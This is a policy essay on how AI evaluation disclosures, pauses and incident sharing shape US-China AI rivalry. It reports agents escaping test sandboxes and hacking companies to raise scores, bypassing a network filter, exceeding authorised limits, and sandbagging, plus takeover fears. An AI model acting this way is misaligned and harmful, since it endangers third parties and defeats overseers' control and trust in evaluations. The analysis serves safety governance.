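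The number of attempts also affects the result. OpenAI counts some of its simulated attacks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that solves a task in 10% of single attempts would pass that test 81% of the time. A rival can reuse prompts and tools to get more out of its own models, so they are more sensitive than budgets and attempt counts.

A rival can use dated scores to work out how fast AI capabilities are improving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and it later found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A rival could learn the pace of the leading developers from these estimates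 without seeing any company's own data.

The date of a published result can also mislead readers about when a model gained an ability. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies the version that solved Cooling Tower as the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. The institute's first test must therefore have used an older version, and the abilities that seemed to have developed over a month already existed at the launch. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the network attack is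 also weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by at least that much in about 26% of such comparisons. Publishing the model's version and completion date with each score would make this mistake less likely, but it would also show a rival exactly when the ability existed.

A threshold label contains much less information than a score, but a series of dated labels still shows roughly how fast a developer is advancing. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability when it launched the model on 5 February 2026, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. A rival can infer from these two labels alone that OpenAI took about seven months to move between the levels. That estimate is uncertain because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so the model may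 not have had the full ability in February, and because companies choose when to announce labels, which may be long after a model acquires the ability. Outsiders also can't tell how large a technical step separates the levels.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 listed which weapons threshold the model had reached and which it had not. Reporting that a model has not reached a threshold shows an upper limit on its ability. This can reduce a rival's fears of both misuse and a hidden lead, if the rival believes the report.

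Publishing a strict safeguard shows what the developer has done to prevent harm, but it also implies that the developer considers the model powerful, so safeguards may not be the easiest item to publish. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected institutions through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws, and committed up to $100 million in credits to it. Giving up sales and spending money in this way makes a company's claim about the model's strength more believable. A country excluded by a restriction may also care more about the exclusion than about the safety reason for it.

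Measures of automated AI research can affect a rival's fear of a sudden jump in AI progress. According to Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is hard for outsiders to check, but a rival that believes it may conclude that American progress is about to speed up. The rival learns much less about safety, because the figure doesn't measure how closely people check the work that Claude leads.

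The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants companies to publish far more about automated research. Its proposed metrics include how often people review or correct the AI's work, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how each company divides its computing power. The review rate is mainly evidence of care, while the gap between internal and public models is almost purely evidence of progress. A developer worried about the race could publish the first and share the second only with a trusted recipient.

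IFP considers the geopolitical risk of publication manageable. It argues that leading companies in both countries probably understand the industry-wide metrics already, so publishing them would not change the balance of capabilities, and it makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. This is a good answer to the worry that disclosure gives away technology, but not to the worry about racing, because a government may be alarmed by a company's figures even if its own engineers learn nothing from them. In the same report, IFP also recommends that the United States extend its lead over foreign competitors. A Chinese official who reads both recommendations may doubt that the openness is meant to reassure.

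### What outsiders can put together

No developer fully controls what a rival learns, because outsiders combine information from many publications. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The scores came from OpenAI's system cards, an Anthropic launch post, safety reports by Meta and Google, academic papers and a private security company. Where the UK institute had published only a graph, Epoch AI read the values off it.

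The index had to leave out the Cooling Tower result because the institute had reported how many attempts succeeded but not the average number of steps, which the index needed. Readers still learned that a model had solved the simulation for the first time, so the announcement served as a warning without adding a data point to the trend.

Rivals can also observe what people do with a model. Epoch AI counted the serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It cautions that higher spending on finding vulnerabilities may explain part of the rise. Still, a foreign intelligence service could have guessed from these counts that something had changed, without reading any evaluations.

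A company that publishes only a rough range of scores gains little if its partners, customers or outside testers publish the exact ones. A rule about how much detail to publish needs to cover everyone who receives the results, but it can't cover the effects of using the model.

### The Mythos case

In 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But in November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration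 then showed little interest in continuing the dialogue.

Mythos appears to have changed that. Shortly before President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that quiet discussions were under way about reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. The newspaper attributed the reversal to alarm in both capitals over the new model. A senior administration official confirmed that the White House wanted a channel but had not decided what form it should take.

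Washington also tightened its control of the technology. On 12 June, three days after the release of a stronger model, Mythos 5, Anthropic revealed that the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to stop giving foreigners access to its frontier models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) explains that the order covered even foreign nationals working for Anthropic, and that the company suspended the models for everyone. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026) reports that the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some partners two weeks later. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that officials were reacting to the model's abilities.

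According to CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the US government also disclosed that the model found certain flaws in those systems within hours. The disclosure shows a government using AI to find its own weaknesses. Beijing can also learn from it that the model can find flaws in classified systems, and that American officials have tried it.

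By August, officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Project Glasswing, while Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, linked the concern to a broader worry that American AI companies could share customer data with their government or military.

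Public Chinese statements dealt more with the politics around the companies than with test results. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account that often signals official thinking, said that before any substantive talks it wanted proof that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes the account's complaint that the United States was turning its own safety boundaries into "the default rules for the entire world". In September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was asked about an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Guo responded by criticising "fearmongering,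 confrontation and vicious competition".

The Mythos disclosures probably contributed to both the diplomacy and the race. The evidence for diplomacy is more direct, because officials linked the discussions to alarm over the model. But those officials were unnamed, and the evidence of Chinese alarm comes largely from American accounts and anonymous sources. The two governments may also have been alarmed about different things. Beijing was reportedly worried about an American weapon, which is a fear about the race, and a government with that worry could want an emergency channel without caring much about accidents.

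The link to the race is only inferred. In July Trump said he didn't want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China", and a White House spokeswoman spoke of innovating to "widen the gap" with the rest of the world. Neither remark mentioned an evaluation, and the US government had wanted to stay ahead long before April. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the 2024 talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Chinese companies kept competing, although in a formal model people in that position might stop gambling. Knowledge Atlas, the developer also known as z.ai, released a new model within days of the June order and used the American restrictions to advertise it.

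Nobody can separate the effect of the published scores from the effects of the model itself, the restricted release and Anthropic's public warnings. If the institute had published only a pass or fail, Beijing would still have known that an American company considered its model too dangerous to sell and had offered it to American allies. China's exclusion from the release may have done more harm than the scores, and a less detailed evaluation wouldn't have changed that exclusion.

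### How much detail, for whom and when

The table lists forms of publication from most to least detailed. Its judgements are estimates that assume the rival believes what it reads.

| Form of disclosure | Evidence of care | Evidence of progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report with methods, scores, versions and dates | Strong, because outsiders can criticise the test | Strong, because outsiders can place the model on a trend | The methods may help attackers and competitors |
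| Score bands | Fairly strong if the method is public | Rough, until a model crosses the edge of a band | A developer can choose edges that suit it |
| Pass or fail at a threshold | Moderate, depending on who set the threshold | A floor or ceiling, and a pace if labels carry dates | One label can hide a near miss |
| Statement that the developer followed its process | Weak unless an outsider confirms it | Almost none | A poor process can satisfy it |
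| Results to a third party only | As strong as the rival's trust in that party | None, unless the results leak | The public and other states learn nothing |

Publishing scores in bands can show or hide an advance, depending on where the band edges fall. On the corporate network attack, Opus 4.6 completed 50% of the steps on average and Mythos Preview 69%. If the institute had reported in quarters, both models would have fallen between 50% and 75%, and a rival would have seen no advance. If it had reported in thirds, only Mythos Preview would have been in the top band. A developer that sets the edges after seeing the results can choose whether to show an advance, so it should set them beforehand, preferably with the rival's agreement.

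Developers also need to choose thresholds carefully. Epoch AI notes that early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look close to Mythos Preview partly because both scored near the maximum on several benchmarks. Passing a test that every leading model passes is little evidence of who is ahead, which helps ease fears of a race, but passing an easy test is also poor evidence that a developer takes safety seriously. The most useful threshold is one tied to a decision about safeguards, because it gives the developer a reason to publish the result other than showing off.

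A third party can receive more than the public does. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) suggests redacted system cards and audit sandboxes, which are controlled settings where outsiders can examine a system. Both ideas are meant for AI that governments use in foreign policy, but they also suit a frontier model with sensitive scores. An auditor would still need a way to convince a suspicious rival without passing on those scores, which is a separate technical problem called attestation.

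The choice of third party can increase a rival's fear of a race. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. IFP thinks some especially sensitive information may be suitable only for the US government. This would help an American regulator a great deal, but a Chinese official would see only that Washington now knows what its companies can do and Beijing doesn't. A body in a third country might reassure China more, although the UK institute would have to overcome distrust over Britain's alliance with the United States.

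A developer can also weaken evidence of progress by delaying publication. Suppose it publishes every score six months late. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimates, it would have grown about 2.4 times by then. On the institute's earlier estimate of eight months, it would have grown about 1.7 times. The rival can correct for the delay but can't be sure by how much. The developer still shows that it tests and reports bad news.

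Warnings that people need to act on shouldn't be delayed. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers need to know before attackers get a similar model. A sensible schedule would give maintainers the specific flaws immediately, publish the safeguards when the developer begins using the model, and release exact scores after a fixed interval. The interval must be the same for strong and weak results, or its length would hint at the scores before they are released.

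### What a rival can infer from silence

An old argument in economics, often called unravelling, suggests that a developer can't avoid the problem by publishing nothing. Suppose that developers have safety results spread evenly from 0 to 100, that publishing is free and that nobody can lie. If all of them stay silent, the audience assumes the average, 50. Every developer with a better result then gains by publishing it. The audience now knows that silent developers are below 50 and assumes 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst results have nothing to gain by publishing, and the audience can treat silence as an admission of a bad result.

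The argument fails if publishing itself harms the developer. Suppose that publishing reveals trade secrets or invites criticism, and that this hurts a developer as much as losing 20 points. A developer with a result of t then publishes only if t − 20 is higher than the result the audience assumes for silent developers. If everyone below t stays silent, the audience assumes t ÷ 2, so the cutoff is where t − 20 = t ÷ 2, or 40. Silent developers with results between 20 and 40 look worse than they are, but publishing would hurt them more. If the harm is equivalent to 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and the audience learns nothing from a developer's silence.

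Silence is also less informative if the audience cannot tell whether a developer ran the test. Suppose that publishing is free again, but half of developers have no result, cannot prove it and are as safe on average as the rest. The audience has to give all silent developers one estimate, and a developer with a poor result can hide among the untested. The cutoff, t, is the average level of everyone who stays silent:

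t = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t ÷ 100) × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (t ÷ 100)]

With these invented numbers, the solution is about 41, so any developer with a result below 41 does better not to publish it. In practice, the rival may think that developers who don't test are more dangerous than average, which would lower its estimate of the silent group and lead more developers to publish.

The argument works only if every audience agrees on what counts as good news, and with AI evaluations they may not. A high score for cyber capability may please investors and frighten a foreign government, while a low score may do the reverse. If a developer withholds its score, the foreign government can't tell whether it is hiding a dangerous lead from rivals or a disappointing model from customers. Silence about safeguards is easier to interpret because nearly every audience prefers strong ones.

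Silence is hardest to interpret in government work. Pozniak and Sania point out that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, models and evaluation standards they use in diplomacy and security, and that their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to say little. A careful ministry and a careless one would both publish nothing, so a foreign observer could not tell them apart and would learn only that the work is secret.

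Disclosure requirements can make silence informative again, because developers can no longer say that publication was optional. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends policies that increase transparency about testing before release and protect outside evaluators. If every developer above a certain size must state whether it ran an agreed test, a missing statement suggests that the developer broke the rule. The requirement need not extend to scores. IFP similarly favours legal mandates for information on risk management and voluntary publication of capability metrics.

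If a developer reports every few months what share of its research is automated and then stops, observers will suspect that the share has jumped, and the silence will be more alarming than if it had never published the figure. Before starting such a series, a developer should decide whether it would publish even the figure it least wants a rival to see.

### When a rival thinks the results are too low

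A low score on a dangerous capability suggests that a model is weaker and less harmful, so it should ease fears about both the race and safety. But a suspicious rival may think that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the developer prefers to look weak.

Testing can be weak even when everyone is honest. In its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The institute cautioned against concluding much from the failure, because the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones. A newer version of the model later completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. Small samples make such reversals likely. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

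A model's ability also depends on what its user does with it. Hickey notes that a state can't be sure what an adversary's model could do in a different setting or after further training on specialised data. A low score for the version a company sells may therefore be weak evidence of what a version adapted by an army can do.

The other suspicion is that the model performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could deliberately train a model to fail certain tests. A model might also do worse in tests without anyone intending it, if its behaviour changes when its instructions look like an evaluation. The two cases look alike to a foreign observer, and the developer may miss the unintended one.

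American officials and analysts have similar doubts about China. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing winning concessions in negotiations by claiming to be behind. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says some people in the AI community wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications is cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at nearly any intellectual task.) According to the newspaper, most insiders believe that Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real aims. But if a Chinese developer published low scores, some people would still be ready to disbelieve them.

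A developer can make a low score more believable by showing how the result changed as testers gave the model more computing power. If the score levelled off well before the limit, the model had probably reached its ceiling. If it was still rising at the limit, as with Mythos Preview, readers should treat it as a minimum. It also helps to let outside testers adapt the model, and to test a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. These steps make it harder to reassure rivals about the race, because a test hard enough to establish the model's ceiling also measures its abilities precisely.

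Reports from independent users are useful because the developer doesn't write them. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it. According to Epoch AI, curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Anthropic had presented the model as a major advance, so a rival would find it hard to dismiss the maintainer's modest assessment as part of the company's effort to look weak. But the assessment covers only one piece of software, and a rival would want many such reports before lowering its estimate of the model.

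## Making a slowdown distinguishable from secret progress

Rivals suspect a developer that announces a pause for the same reason they suspect one that reports a low score. They can't see whether the work has stopped, and a company that planned to surprise them would have good reason to claim it had. Companies also use "pause" to mean several different things.

### What a pause can leave running

A company can stop any of the activities in the table and carry on with the rest. In pre-training, developers create a base model by training it to predict vast amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, they then give the model tasks and reward it for succeeding. They use this second stage to turn the model into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

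| Activity | What a foreign observer can see | Effect on progress if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Very little, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing | The next base model comes later |
| Reinforcement learning | Very little, for the same reason | Existing models stop improving as agents |
| Internal use | Leaks, and whatever figures the company publishes | Research slows, if the models were doing much of it |
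| Outside testing | The testers' reports, or their absence | None |
| Public release | The date, the price and who has access | None directly |

The activities that matter most in a race are the hardest to see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 let countries keep testing nuclear weapons underground because nobody could detect those tests from a distance. An AI treaty that likewise banned only what others could detect would ban releases and permit training. It would be easy to verify but wouldn't slow anyone down. Cancelling a release might even speed up research, since it would free up the chips needed to run that model for customers.

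### Four ways to read a quiet period

When a leading company goes quiet, a rival may suppose that it is being careful, that it is working in secret, that its latest model has failed, or that it hopes others will stop too. Caution should ease the rival's fears of losing the race and of an accident, although news of the danger that prompted it may be alarming. Secret work raises both fears because it continues without scrutiny. A failed model makes the company look less threatening in the race, but if the model failed by ignoring its instructions, the rival has a new reason to fear an accident. A company that pauses to get others to stop may be sincere about the danger, but a rival will suspect it of trying to halt its competitors while it is ahead.

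The company's silence is consistent with all of these. The rival should learn more from the company's next model, because a real pause ought to make it later or weaker than the trend predicts. But this can reveal only long pauses. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic has cited findings that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a two-week pause would leave models handling tasks about 8% shorter than they otherwise would, and a six-month pause about 65% shorter. The error margins on Epoch AI's index are too wide for it to reveal a two-week pause.

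### What the companies paused in 2026

In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

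On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause in "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a model that already exists). The phrase "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pre-training could have continued, since predicting text requires no tools. The Associated Press reported a pause in training the latest models, and attributed the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, not to the chatbot incident. So even American readers could disagree about what had stopped and why.

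A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

Caution explains OpenAI's conduct best. A company looking for a pretext would be unlikely to choose one that made it look negligent, and OpenAI did not announce that its pauses depended on what competitors did. Technical failure could also explain the shelved release, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Nothing in these events shows that OpenAI hid progress, but an outsider could not rule it out, because OpenAI still had the base model, the chips and the staff.

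The August pause ended when the large run restarted on 28 August, and six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could hardly have built the model in six days, so it must have done most of the training before the run restarted, quite possibly before the pause. A strong model that appears soon after a pause is therefore weak evidence of cheating, though a suspicious official might take Astra's release as proof that work had never stopped. OpenAI gave no end date for the September pause, but said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

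Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities on 23 July. According to its post of 31 August, it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had good reason to stop testing, because its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Halting the tests made an accident less likely, but it also hid progress from foreign governments, which learn what Anthropic's models can do partly from outside tests, as they did with Mythos Preview.

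Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may see more than the cyber testers did, but a foreign government now gets their judgement instead of a published score.

### Slowing down and staying ahead

These pauses were brief responses to particular incidents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a longer slowdown for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as disobedient as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers (a botnet).

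Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should stop training. His plan begins with evaluators inside each company, continues with coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with whatever coordination authoritarian governments will accept. The New Indian Express lists four levels for that last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

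The same essay warns that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" (quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

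Amodei thinks these aims fit together. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. A country that is six months ahead can lose about six months without falling behind, and chip controls let it lose more. Slowing China down thus gives American companies time for safety work.

Suppose the United States leads China by 6 points on some scale of AI capability and both countries gain 12 points a year. If the United States slows to 8 points a year and China doesn't, the lead shrinks to 2 points after a year. If chip controls also cut China's progress to 6 points, the lead grows to 8 instead. An American safety researcher would then see the most advanced models improving a third more slowly, while a Chinese official would see China's progress halved and the gap wider than before.

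Chinese state media read the essay this way. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, which described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. President Trump responded that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", which gave Beijing little reason to expect an American slowdown.

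Beijing's suspicion predates the essay. When Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing sees proposed limits as a trap, he was referring to American diplomacy in general. If China cares mainly about practical applications, as it claims, and only American companies are racing to build AGI, a joint slowdown would require China to accept limits because of a danger the United States is creating. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, doubts that China is so uninterested in AGI and thinks its companies are behind because they lack computing power, not by choice. Anthropic has likewise argued that limited computing power keeps Chinese laboratories from catching up, which gives Beijing another reason to see chip controls as the part of the plan that matters.

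On 4 June Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause frontier development. The Fudan commentary, which five researchers published on 17 June, is a more detailed Chinese response. The researchers point out that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before its call and launched two new models five days after it. They argue that the company's warnings also advertise its technical strength to investors. They also note that Anthropic had reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive cyber operations, which makes it an odd sponsor for a global pause.

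Launching the models broke no promise, because Anthropic had proposed a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries joined and could verify each other's conduct, as the researchers acknowledge. Their argument about verification is harder to answer, because a company can claim to have slowed down while it keeps improving models internally. In May the US Department of Defense also agreed to put AI from eight technology companies on its classified networks, where outsiders can see even less.

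That is the closest any of these Chinese statements comes to alleging concealment, but it was made two months before OpenAI's August pause and describes only what a company could do. The Global Times and the Foreign Ministry were responding to Amodei's essay, and neither is reported to have accused OpenAI or Anthropic of working in secret during a pause. Their remarks are evidence of how Beijing sees American proposals, but poor evidence of how it interpreted the pauses.

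The New Indian Express uses a formal model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to explain what might change Beijing's response. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei assumes in his essay that China would do this, and he proposes export controls to prevent it. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it runs short of chips. By the newspaper's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

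### Costs that a secret programme would avoid

A rival has reason to believe a declared pause if it would cost a company working in secret more than one that had really stopped. Patell and Guest describe four kinds of cost that might make restraint believable. They have in mind a promise not to use AI to threaten another country's survival, which differs from a pause because the victim of an attack would notice it, while perhaps nobody would notice a broken pause.

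A state ties its hands when it arranges to lose something if it breaks its word, for example by making its promise in public. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state would gain V by exploiting its dominance and lose m by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise if m is at least V. In that case, restrained and aggressive states both make the same promise and keep it, so the rival is safe even though it learns nothing about their intentions.

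A state that promises to pause is penalized only if somebody discovers that it broke the promise. If G is the gain from working in secret, q is the chance of discovery and m is the penalty, the promise holds when q × m is at least G. At a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain.

Voters may not impose a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader at the polls for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. A law could work better, because a company that broke it would face the courts whatever voters thought of China. Amodei proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A rival would still have to believe that the American government would enforce such a law against companies it relies on to stay ahead.

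A company's own pledge constrains it less, since the company can rewrite it. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under that rule, a pause is evidence that Anthropic is well ahead, and it will alarm a government that fears losing the race more if Anthropic follows the rule faithfully.

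A state incurs sunk costs immediately, and nothing it does later changes them. Patell and Guest find that sunk costs can't reveal restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and will accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Lost revenue can't reveal restraint either. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would have lost the same sales if it had kept improving the model in secret. A real pause also sacrifices progress, but a rival can't see that loss.

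Installment costs are also owed whatever the state does, but they fall due later. For example, a company could sign a five-year contract to pay for outside evaluators. A company that meant to cheat would be willing to pay the fee to keep up the deception, so the payments prove little. The contract is still useful if it keeps the evaluators on site.

With reducible costs, the state pays first and gets some of the money or property back if it behaves well. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A pause would need a stricter version, because it would forbid remote training. The host could keep the chips switched off until the pause ended. This is expensive, but it is the only one of the four costs that directly slows the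 work. It fails if the state has enough other chips to carry on, or if it gains more from secret progress than the chips held abroad are worth.

All these costs have to keep mattering as AI changes the balance of power, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Automated research makes the problem worse for a pause because it could make secret work more valuable over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a month's secret work doubled every four months. A penalty that equalled the gain at the start would equal only an eighth of it a year later.

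Intentions can also change, which is the type-shift problem behind the earlier calculation of when a rival would attack a leader that might turn aggressive. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once dominance is within reach. Companies change their positions too. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February, asked for a coordinated pause mechanism in June and proposed pacing in September. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements may be compatible, since most depend on what other developers do, but a foreign official planning years ahead can't rely much on any one of them.

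A pause is easier to make believable than a promise never to exploit dominance, because a pause has to last only months. But Patell and Guest warn that signaling restraint can reveal a new capability. They worry that special rules for AI-designed weapons would suggest that such weapons were coming. OpenAI's pauses similarly drew attention to agents that could break into other companies.

### What the announcement should contain

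OpenAI's phrase about tool use shows why a developer should define the scope of a pause in advance. The announcement should say which activities will stop, which models and sites the pause covers, and whether staff may still use the models for research. However, a company can get around a precise definition by moving work to a smaller model, a partner or a classified network that the definition leaves out. A very exact definition may also reveal to a rival what the company was about to build. Describing categories of work, with a size limit for models, reveals less than naming projects.

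The developer should also name a test that its systems must pass before it resumes, such as a set number of attempts in which agents fail to escape a sealed network. Outsiders can check a test result, but they can't check a condition like "when we are confident." A fixed date is also easy to check, but it has no connection with the danger. The developer might choose an easy test, so an outside body should approve it before the pause begins. If the developer also reserves the right to resume when a competitor moves ahead, it should say so at the start. Otherwise the rival will see the pause end early and assume that the safety reason was false.

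Someone outside the company has to confirm that the work stopped, and embedded evaluators could do this. Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests shows how a pause can remove outside observers just when a rival most needs them. If the tests are dangerous, the developer can stop them and still let the testers inspect its records. Confirmation fails if the rival distrusts the evaluators, or if the evaluators see only the sites that the company shows them, since a secret project would be somewhere else.

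Finally, the company should account for the computing power that the pause freed. It might move chips from training to serving customers, who would notice lower prices or higher usage limits. That would give a foreign government some evidence that didn't come from the company. But training and serving look alike from outside, and safety research can make a model more capable. Even small gaps in the account matter, since 2% of a company's 100,000 chips would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours over 60 days.

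These requirements work better together. A clear scope gives the evaluators something to check, and their presence raises the chance of catching cheating, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

### When a pause is worth making anyway

OpenAI could benefit from its August pause even if China didn't believe the pause was real. Its agents had attacked other companies, and better containment protects Americans from such attacks. A developer that discovers a problem like this should pause first and then work out how to describe the pause.

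The usual objection is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to somebody less careful. Anthropic made this point in its June proposal, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition blaming "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. The objection applies mainly to long pauses. On the four-month doubling trend, a company that pauses for two weeks falls only slightly behind, and that may be enough time to repair a faulty test environment. Amodei wants an extra year or two for research, so he asks others to slow down as well.

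How much a pause improves safety still depends on what the rival believes. A rival may speed up out of fear if it thinks the pause is fake, or to catch up if it thinks the pause is real, as in the Subversion case, so being believed is not always an advantage. A developer deciding whether to stop alone should assume the less favourable of these responses and ask whether repairing the fault is still worth the lost time. It almost certainly is if the fault is as serious as agents breaking out and attacking strangers' computers.

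## Sharing incident reports and safety methods with a rival

If an escaped AI agent attacks a foreign government's computers, officials there have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident or espionage. The developer's own government may know which it was. It can tell them, and it can also share methods that make such accidents rarer. Unlike a published evaluation, this information goes only to the rival government, which needs it badly but may also be able to exploit it.

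### What a useful report gives away

To stop the damage, officials who receive an incident report need to know which systems the agent entered, when and by what route, and whether any copy is still running. To work out what caused it, they also need to know what task the agent was doing, which safeguard failed and what the developer has repaired.

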